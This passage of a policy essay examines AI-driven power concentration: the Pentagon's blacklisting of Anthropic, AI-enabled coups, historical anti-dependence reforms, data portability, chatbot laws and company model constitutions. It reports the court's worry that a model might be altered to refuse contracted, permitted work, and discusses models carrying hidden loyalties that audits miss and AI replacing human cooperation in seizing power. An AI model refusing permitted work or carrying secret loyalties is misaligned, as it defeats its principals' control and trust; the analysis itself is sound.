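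By then the two sides were already arguing. In September 2025 the department had insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that it drop those as well. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered that the company "cannot in good conscience accede". He accepted that the military should make operational decisions, but argued that current AI wasn't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

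At the end of February, on the eve of the American war with Iran, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said he would blacklist the company. OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon within hours. On 4 March Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two separate laws. The label, which the government had normally kept for companies tied to foreign adversaries, barred defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

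Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts, with opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended one in March and struck it down in August as a violation of free speech. She found that the government had acted out of "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. The Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the other, and upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one.

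The Washington majority didn't dispute Lin's conclusions but thought the law before it didn't depend on motives, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic admits that it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic might alter Claude to refuse work the department considered necessary and permitted by contract. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law doesn't treat a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk.

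Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, arguing that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that could apply to every government contractor. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. The petition was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case because that court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Pentagon's ban stands in the meantime, but it covers only work for the Defense Department.

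On the day Morse's article appeared, the Pentagon's head of technology, Emil Michael, told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him complaining that Anthropic's terms ruled out weapons development and software for managing battles. Those restrictions are much broader than the two Anthropic describes, and the public accounts don't show which description is accurate.

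### Who depended on whom?

The Pentagon clearly depended on Claude for a while. It used Anthropic's models to support operations against Iran after the talks collapsed, and it didn't say it had stopped using the company's products until around the end of September. So it took about seven months to leave a supplier it had publicly called a danger to national security.

The department could leave Anthropic because it had already arranged to use models from Google, OpenAI and xAI. It treated Anthropic's Mythos model differently because of the model's hacking abilities. In May Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment" that the whole government was dealing with. Littlejohn concluded from the government's renewed interest that the government now needed Anthropic more than Anthropic needed it. He wrote before the September ruling and before the Pentagon finished removing Claude,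 and his claim seems true of Mythos at most.

Anthropic hardly needed the $200 million contract, which was worth about 0.25 per cent of the $81.3 billion it raised when it sold shares to the public on 19 November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. But Anthropic says the blacklisting cost it billions in lost business. The government's leverage came mainly from its power over other companies, which had to choose between using Claude for defence work and keeping the Pentagon as a customer.

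Emerson measured power by how much resistance it can overcome. On that measure, neither the Pentagon nor Anthropic had won by late November. Anthropic could refuse the government's terms and had kept its two restrictions, even though the Pentagon could expel the company from its supply chain. But Anthropic couldn't stop the Pentagon from buying similar models elsewhere.

The dispute also complicates the usual case for competition. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI companies to put terms in government contracts that forbid using AI to help with a coup. They expect technically enforced terms to help because a leader couldn't remove them alone. But the Pentagon could avoid Anthropic's terms without removing them, by finding suppliers whose terms it preferred. Competition keeps a government from depending on one company, but it also makes it harder for any one company to restrain a government.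 Anthropic's two restrictions covered mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, both of which could be very useful to a president who wanted to stay in power illegally.

States don't always want to overrule companies, either. Singh and Reuel list many ways states could do so, such as competition law, compulsory safety checks, limits on chip exports and control of the electricity grid. But governments also subsidise AI companies, shield them from competition cases and promote them as national champions. In Hadshar's story, the government has the legal powers it needs to stop Apex but doesn't use them because it fears China.

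### What if rulers no longer need people?

All these cases took place in a world where people with power need many others to cooperate. In March 1920 Wolfgang Kapp and a brigade of soldiers seized Berlin and declared a new German government. Civil servants ignored his orders, officials at the central bank refused to give him money, and a general strike shut down the city. He fled after four days, although nobody had beaten his soldiers in battle.

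A large conspiracy is also hard to keep secret. Suppose a plan needs 1,000 people, and each has a 1 per cent chance of exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody does is about one in 23,000. If the plan needs only 20 people, the chance rises to 82 per cent. Real conspirators choose people they trust, so their chance is higher than the first figure, but a plan that needs fewer people is still much more likely to stay secret.

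Forethought's central argument is that AI could make this cooperation unnecessary. Today even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse. If AI systems did their jobs and obeyed one person, a strike like the one in Berlin would change nothing. The ruler could even replace the allies who had helped in the coup. To illustrate how many people this might involve, 80,000 Hours notes that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and that Amazon employs about 1.5 million.

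The best argument that control might become irreversible, although it never has before, is that what ended past regimes might not end future ones. Deng's informal power ended with old age, but 80,000 Hours suggests that AI systems could go on enforcing a ruler's wishes after death. Defeat by another country has ended many other regimes, but a regime that dominated the whole world would have no foreign enemies.

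People who expect power to stay divided reply that no single person is likely to control all this AI. Several companies make models of similar quality, some open-weight. Governments could use one provider's systems to check another's. 80,000 Hours accepts that AI may be less powerful than its makers hope, or that the leading company's advantage may stay small even when AI does most AI research. People who hold power now would also fight to keep it, and anyone planning a coup would have to worry that the AI might act against them.

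It is also unclear how soon AI could do enough of the work. 80,000 Hours cites a survey in which AI researchers gave even odds that AI would be able to do every human task by 2047, but gave 2116 as the date for automating every occupation. The two questions are so similar that the gap suggests researchers don't have firm views about either.

This reply works well against the idea that one AI provider will soon rule everyone else, but less well against Kulveit and colleagues' argument, because ten companies could compete fiercely in an economy that hardly needed human workers. The owners of AI would then share power, while most people would still have none. Free models wouldn't fully solve this, since someone must own the computers that run them.

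### What would change the odds?

| View | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Erosion and seizure combine | A provider defeats a law with forecasts that officials could get only from its own systems | Officials regularly check one provider's advice against another's and rule against the provider |
| The main danger is a coup | An army replaces many soldiers with systems from one supplier, or auditors find a secret loyalty in a model already in use | Auditors reliably find loyalties that researchers have hidden in test models, and armies buy from several suppliers |
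| People lose influence gradually | As taxes on AI profits replace taxes on wages, governments cut services and ignore voters | Countries with little paid work keep fair elections and generous services |
| A feudal order is forming | Customers stay through repeated price rises, and courts leave disputes to the providers' own rules | Customers keep moving, and courts overrule providers |
| Power stays divided | Rivals and open models keep up with the leader even as AI does more AI research | One provider gets far ahead and stays there for years |

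Some of these signs would appear early enough to act on. An army has to sign contracts before it can depend on a supplier, and governments publish where their tax revenue comes from. A secret loyalty is much harder to detect, because a model that hid one would look just like a model without one. Until auditors can reliably find the loyalties that researchers plant to test them, a clean audit will be weak evidence that a model is safe to put in charge of weapons.

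## What has loosened such dependence, and what could do so for AI?

Reforms have made people less dependent on landlords, party bosses and bankers, often without removing them. A reform can give dependants better alternatives, limit the stronger party's discretion, keep that party from learning too much about them, as Chile's official ballot did, or help them act together. Emerson's balancing moves included finding alternatives and banding together, but not rules or secrecy. Two American reforms, aimed at men like Plunkitt and Morgan, show how much such changes can achieve and what drawbacks they have.

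### Civil service reform

When a new party took over an American government in the 19th century, it could dismiss the staff and hire its own supporters. Employees canvassed for the party and often had to pay it part of their wages. The Pendleton Act of 1883 required open examinations for some federal jobs and banned forced contributions. Later governments extended its protection to nearly all federal employees, but by 1936 only nine states had a general civil service law.

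Folke, Hirano and Snyder (2010), in *Patronage and Elections in U.S. States*, used these differences in timing to estimate how much control of jobs helped a party. A party that barely won a state legislature was about 25 percentage points more likely to keep it over the next four elections under patronage than under civil service. Parties that had already been in power for years benefited most from patronage. Before reform they won about three out of four very close elections, but afterwards they had no such advantage. Folke and colleagues couldn't tell whether these parties had saved their resources for close contests or had cheated.

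City machines declined slowly. Reid and Kurth (1992), in *The Rise and Fall of Urban Political Patronage Machines*, cite a survey of thirty cities in which patronage affected half in 1870, over 70 per cent between 1890 and 1910, and still 65 per cent in 1930. They doubt that reformers caused much of the decline. They think machines suited poor voters who spoke many languages and needed individual help, because local party workers could tailor that help to each family. In their view, this became a less efficient way to win votes as voters grew richer and more alike.

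Both findings could be right. A law that requires hiring by examination takes away the jobs a boss can offer, but a family that can't pay its rent may still need his help. By Reid and Kurth's account, prosperity gave such families an alternative to the boss.

Reform also improved some public services. The American Economic Association's *Building better bureaucracy* (2024) summarises a study by Abhay Aneja and Guo Xu, which found that delivery errors fell by roughly 20 per cent in post offices covered by the Pendleton reforms. The main reason was that clerks and carriers no longer lost their jobs after each election.

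Kuipers and Sahn (2022), in *The Representational Consequences of Municipal Civil Service Reform*, found that civil service reform pushed immigrants out of city jobs only in the largest cities, although many historians believed that reformers wanted examinations for that purpose. In small and medium-sized cities, where immigrants had rarely controlled the political machine, they gained manual jobs. But a stricter comparison, between cities just above and just below the population at which state law required reform, showed no effect either way.

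Some of the power that parties lost went to other people. Without their employees' contributions, parties turned to businesses for money. Individual politicians may also have become harder to remove. According to CDDRL's *Civil Service Reform and Reelection Rates in the United States*, the political scientist Miriam Golden has argued that civil service reform raised state legislators' re-election rates.

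### The Clayton Act

After the Pujo committee's report on Morgan and his allies, Congress restricted shared directors in the Clayton Act of 1914. Section 8 barred the same person from sitting on the boards of large competing companies. Section 10 barred bankers from the boards of railways whose shares and bonds they underwrote, or sold to investors. This arrangement had been common, and institutions represented on a railway's board underwrote 41 per cent of its securities on average, according to NBER's *Investment Banks as Corporate Monitors in the Early 20th Century*.

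Congress repeatedly postponed Section 10, which took effect in 1921 after President Woodrow Wilson vetoed another delay. Supporters had expected it to free railways from bankers who overcharged them and pushed them into bad investments. But Frydman and Hilt (2016), in *Investment Banks as Corporate Monitors in the Early 20th Century United States*, found that railways with strong ties to their underwriters invested less after 1921, fell in value and paid more to borrow. Their summary for the LSE puts the fall in investment at 28 per cent of the average rate in 1920, and the other effects at 2 to 5 per cent. Industrial firms and utilities, which Section 10 didn't cover, showed no such change.

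These results suggest that Morgan's kind of supervision had some value for the companies he supervised, which helps to interpret DeLong's finding about share prices. But a tie can benefit a railway and still harm its competitors or passengers, and Frydman and Hilt didn't measure such harm. Congress repealed Section 10 in 1990, according to *History and Overview of Section 8*.

Section 8 of the Clayton Act, which restricts competing companies from sharing directors, is still law and has some effect. In 2009 the Federal Trade Commission investigated Apple and Google, which had two directors in common. Eric Schmidt, Google's chief executive, left Apple's board that August, and the other shared director left Google's in October. But there is little research on how much competition the law has protected.

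Section 8 would be a poor tool for separating AI developers from their backers, because most of those ties are investments and cloud contracts. A broader ban could repeat what happened with the railways. A developer cut off from Amazon's or Microsoft's money would be more independent but would probably build less, especially if it was small.

### Taking data elsewhere

Data portability means that people can take a copy of their data to another service, which makes it easier to leave the one they use. Interoperability means that different services work together, as when a customer of one telephone network calls a customer of another, so people may not have to choose a single service.

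Evidence from the telephone industry suggests that portability can help even customers who stay with their provider. From 1993, American firms could keep their toll-free numbers when they changed telephone company. Brian Viard found in *Do Switching Costs Make Markets More or Less Competitive?* (2007) that AT&T then accepted lower profit margins on contracts with business customers.

AI providers' import tools already give users some portability, but a provider can withdraw them. European Union law gives users some firmer rights, though none of the main laws mentions an assistant's memory by name.

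| EU law | Whom it binds | What it offers someone who wants to leave | Does it cover an assistant's memory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation | Almost anyone who handles personal data | A machine-readable copy of data the person provided | Chats and saved facts, yes. The provider's own inferences, probably not |
| Data Act | Sellers of cloud services, including much online software | Help with switching and an export of data that the customer's use generated | Probably much of it, except what the provider can protect as a trade secret |
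| Digital Markets Act | Very large companies, for services that the Commission has designated | Free, continuous access to data the user provided or generated | Only if the assistant is a designated service or part of one |
| Digital Services Act | Online intermediaries, with extra duties for the largest | No right to move data | No |

The Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, is the most useful of these laws to firms. A provider can't require more than two months' notice before a switch begins, and must normally complete the switch within 30 days, or within seven months if it shows that a faster move is technically impossible. From 12 January 2027 it can't charge for switching. But it may still charge a penalty for ending a fixed-term contract early, so the law won't release a firm from a promise to spend millions with one cloud company.

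The Digital Markets Act would help consumers more if it applied to AI assistants. It lists "virtual assistants" among its services, but by the start of 2026 the Commission hadn't designated any. It had designated Google's Android, and in January 2026 it opened proceedings to specify how Google must let rival AI services use the same Android features as Gemini. Such access matters for agents because a rival that can't open apps or read the screen is a poor substitute for one that can.

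Under the General Data Protection Regulation, people can ask to see what a provider has inferred about them. These inferences may be the part of an assistant's memory that took longest to build, but the provider doesn't have to supply them in a form that a competitor's assistant can use.

Portability's main drawback is the risk to privacy. The data in the Cambridge Analytica scandal came from an app that Facebook allowed to collect information about both the users who installed it and their friends. An assistant's memory may likewise include a sister's illness or a colleague's divorce, and neither person has agreed to have those details moved to another provider. A complete export also makes it easier for a thief who gets into the account to take everything.

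Firms can reduce their dependence without any new law by buying from several providers. In the earlier example, a firm's provider could worsen its terms by 50 a month, 20 of which came from the cost of moving. If the firm spends 3 a month keeping a second provider's model tested and ready, and this cuts the cost of moving to 5, its current provider could worsen the terms by only 35. But a second provider may protect the firm less than it expects. Marciniak notes that two companies' models may depend on the same cloud or chip supplier, so one failure could disable both.

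### Rules for refusing a customer

Better alternatives don't help a customer who needs a model that no competitor can match. A rule of non-discriminatory access would make the provider offer the same terms to everyone who meets published conditions. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) argues that the internet grew because newcomers could get non-discriminatory access to its standards, and that large technology companies, once dominant, closed off what they had built. It recommends that AI policy keep data, computing power and models open enough for others to build on.

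Competition authorities can sometimes already require a company to keep its service open to rivals. In December 2025 Italy's authority ordered Meta to suspend terms that would have shut rival AI chatbots out of WhatsApp, where Meta offers its own chatbot. Such an order is harder to justify for a model like Mythos than for a messaging app, because opening the model to everyone would also give criminals access to it.

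A possible compromise is for the provider, or preferably an outside body, to publish the safety conditions and admit anyone who meets them, as in a civil service examination. But published conditions can hide a lot of discretion. Kuipers and Sahn describe an 1886 New York examination for bridge keepers in which the examiner had to judge whether the applicant was "apparently a sound man in all respects". Requiring customers to be "trusted" would leave at least as much discretion.

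Notice before a cut-off is a more modest protection, but it could still help a lot. In the earlier example, the firm whose provider has a close rival gains 100 a month from the service, and would gain 90 from the rival's after a move costing 60. Suppose the move takes two months. If the provider cuts the firm off overnight, the firm loses 200 in the first two months, 100 over the next ten and 60 for the move, or 360 in a year. With two months' notice, it can move before the service ends and loses only 180, which halves the loss the provider can threaten.

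Since 2020, EU law has required online marketplaces and similar services to give business users reasons and 30 days' notice before closing their accounts, with exceptions such as repeated violations. The law covers only services that connect businesses with consumers, so it wouldn't have helped Windsurf. A similar rule for AI models would need an exception for suspected attackers, and someone would have to check afterwards that the provider hadn't abused that exception.

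Whether users can appeal a suspension may depend on how the EU classifies a chatbot. Under the Digital Services Act, hosting services, which store information for their users, must give reasons when they suspend an account for breaking their rules. Online platforms, which store information and spread it to the public, must also handle complaints and take part in outside dispute settlement, although the outcome isn't binding.

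In *Between search and platform*, Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue that ChatGPT is a hosting service that combines a search engine with features of a platform. It searches the web, stores prompts and lets users share custom versions of the chatbot. Its search feature had an average of 120.4 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025. The Commission can place its strictest duties, including risk assessments and independent audits, on search engines and platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. If the Commission accepted the whole argument, users would be able to challenge a suspension and outsiders would be able to check the company.

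All these rules give more power to whoever enforces them. A regulator that can order a provider to serve one customer can also pressure it to drop another, and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic shows how far a government may go when it dislikes a company's conduct. The remedy therefore also requires courts that can overrule the regulator.

### Contacts with officials

Disclosure makes informal ties easier for rivals and journalists to challenge. Since 2014, European commissioners have had to publish their meetings with lobbyists, and in 2025 the Commission extended the duty to its managers. In Britain, published lists of ministers' meetings revealed the dinners that Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, had with OpenAI's Sam Altman. But such lists usually include little about what people discussed, and companies can move sensitive conversations to private messages.

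A cooling-off period stops former officials from lobbying for some time after they leave. Former US senators must wait two years before lobbying Congress, and former members of the House must wait one. The wait should reduce the value of their contacts, because some of their colleagues will retire or lose elections in the meantime. A stricter ban could also stop behind-the-scenes advice of the kind Rishi Sunak remained free to give. But some of the engineers governments need for testing AI would refuse a public job if it kept them out of their industry for years.

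### Keeping the provider from knowing

The closest equivalent to a secret ballot for AI is a system in which the provider can't read what its users write. Apple has built something like this for the AI features on its phones. Requests that are too demanding for the phone go to servers that Apple designed so that its own staff can't see the contents. Outside researchers can inspect the servers' software.

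If a provider couldn't tell which of its users were poor, lonely or politically undecided, it would find it much harder to single them out for favours or pressure. It would also find it harder to notice someone planning an attack, and it couldn't study how often its model encourages false beliefs, as Anthropic has done with Claude. A less drastic measure would be to hide applicants' names from the staff who decide on credits and early access. This works only where the decision doesn't depend on who the applicant is, so it wouldn't work for decisions about access to Mythos.

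### Rules for companion chatbots

California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, has been in force since January 2026. It covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, but not those used only for purposes such as customer service. If a reasonable person might think the companion is human, the operator must make clear that it is an AI. The operator must also have a published procedure for responding to talk of suicide, which includes referring the user to a crisis service.

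If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must by default remind them at least every three hours that the companion isn't human and that they should take a break. It must also take reasonable steps to keep the companion from producing sexually explicit images for minors or telling them to take part in sexual acts. From July 2027, operators must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

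The law does little about attachment itself. An early version of the bill required operators to take steps against unpredictable rewards that keep people using the app, but legislators removed that requirement. Reminders every three hours also come too late for most of the behaviour that worried researchers, since people in Kirk and colleagues' trial became attached to warm chatbots in sessions of five to ten minutes.

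China's rules on human-like AI services took effect in July 2026. The draft its internet regulator published in December 2025 went much further than California's law. It told companies not to aim at replacing users' social lives or making them addicted, and not to obstruct anyone who wanted to leave a conversation. That would rule out many of the farewells that De Freitas and colleagues recorded. Under the draft, companies would also have to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use, have a person take over when someone mentioned suicide, and get a guardian's consent before offering emotional companionship to a minor. They would have to handle the closure of a service properly, for example by warning users in advance, which might have made the loss of an app like Soulmate easier for its users.

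The draft also required companies to assess users' emotions and dependence, and to intervene if they saw signs of addiction. To do this, a company would have to watch people closely when they are most vulnerable. Services with a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users would have to submit safety assessments to the authorities. A rule meant to weaken a company's hold on lonely people could therefore give both the company and the state more information about them.

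### Promises companies make about their own models

Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, setting out how it wants the model to behave. The constitution says reliance is acceptable if users would endorse it on reflection, as when someone wants working code but doesn't want to learn programming. But Anthropic doesn't want Claude to encourage reliance that isn't in the user's interest. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should give that support while showing that it cares about the person having other people to turn to.

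The constitution compares Claude to the soldiers and officials whose refusal has stopped coups. It says Claude should refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. Claude should judge legitimacy by whether people gain power through a fair process, stay accountable and act openly. Helping with an attempt to seize extreme and illegitimate control over society is one of a few things Claude must never do, whatever the argument for it. But Anthropic says the constitution covers its main, generally available models, and that some specialised models don't fully fit it.

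OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. In the versions from late 2025, OpenAI said that its assistant should support users' ties to other people and not encourage isolation or emotional reliance. It also said that the assistant must not steer users towards an agenda of its own or treat OpenAI's revenue as a goal. OpenAI promised not to let anyone use its models to undermine human autonomy or people's participation in civic life. That promise should bind OpenAI too, but the Model Spec had no rule as direct as Anthropic's about the model refusing the company that made it, and it ranked OpenAI's instructions above everyone else's.

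Outsiders can check some of this. Anyone can tell a chatbot they are lonely and see how it responds, or say goodbye 200 times and count the replies that urge them to stay. The promise about power is much harder to test. Researchers could pose as Anthropic executives and ask Claude for help with a coup, but real executives could use a model that no outsider can access, or train a new one without that rule. Employees would be the most likely to notice, and they would need legal protection to speak out.

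A regulator could punish companies that broke their published promises. *Platform Federalism* (Monteiro, 2026) argues that this would achieve little for social media, because companies would rewrite their promises in vaguer language, as they have done with privacy policies. When users have claimed in court that a platform broke its commitments, courts have found the commitments unlikely to deceive the public. A company can also delete a promise, as Google did with its promise on AI weapons. Written limits are still useful because they give employees and journalists something definite to hold a company to.

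### Giving users power together

Monteiro proposes that user communities, such as Facebook groups or Reddit forums, should decide what members may post, how to rank it and how their part of the site works. The platform company would keep specified powers, such as removing child abuse material, detecting organised manipulation and disciplining communities that break the common rules. A compact between users and the company would set out this division, and an agreed body or the courts would settle disputes about it.

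Assemblies of randomly chosen users would draw up demands, and users would then bargain with the company collectively, as a union does. To make the threat of leaving believable, a community could vote to move to another service and take its data along, while members who objected could opt out. That way, people wouldn't have to leave one by one and lose touch with each other, and no single member could move the others' data to a site they disliked.

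Reddit shows why Monteiro wants a binding compact. Volunteers already run its forums, but when many of them closed their forums in 2023 to protest new charges for outside apps, Reddit took some over. Under his scheme, the volunteers could have challenged the takeovers as a violation of the compact.

He also doubts that competition alone would give users power. If people could choose among many companies' filters for the same social network, most might keep the default or switch to the same new one, and that company would then decide for them. He acknowledges that his own remedy has drawbacks, since volunteer moderators can be arbitrary or corrupt, some communities exist to harm others, and somebody has to pay for the assemblies and disputes.

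The scheme would be harder to apply to AI. Most people use an assistant alone, so they have no community that a company could hand power to. Monteiro sees a similar difficulty with TikTok, where he thinks assemblies could still help but regular users would gain less. He would persuade social media companies to accept a compact by making their legal immunity for users' posts depend on it. An AI company would have less to lose by refusing, because it is doubtful whether that immunity covers text its own model writes.

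Some groups of AI users could organise anyway. Developers who build on the same model know each other, hospitals and universities already buy other things jointly, and the #Keep4o campaigners found one another within days. A permanent association could tell its members what a provider had demanded of others, keep a tested alternative ready and negotiate notice periods for everyone. It could also gain some power of its own, and the provider might win over its leaders by giving them early access.

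Companies have tried asking the public for advice. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, then trained an experimental model on the result. Meta has run several forums on AI with Stanford researchers. But in each case the company chose the question and remained free to ignore the answer. Meta also spent heavily on an independent Oversight Board but kept control, because the board's decisions bind the company only in the few cases the board hears. Monteiro concludes that companies are unlikely to give up such power unless their incentives change.
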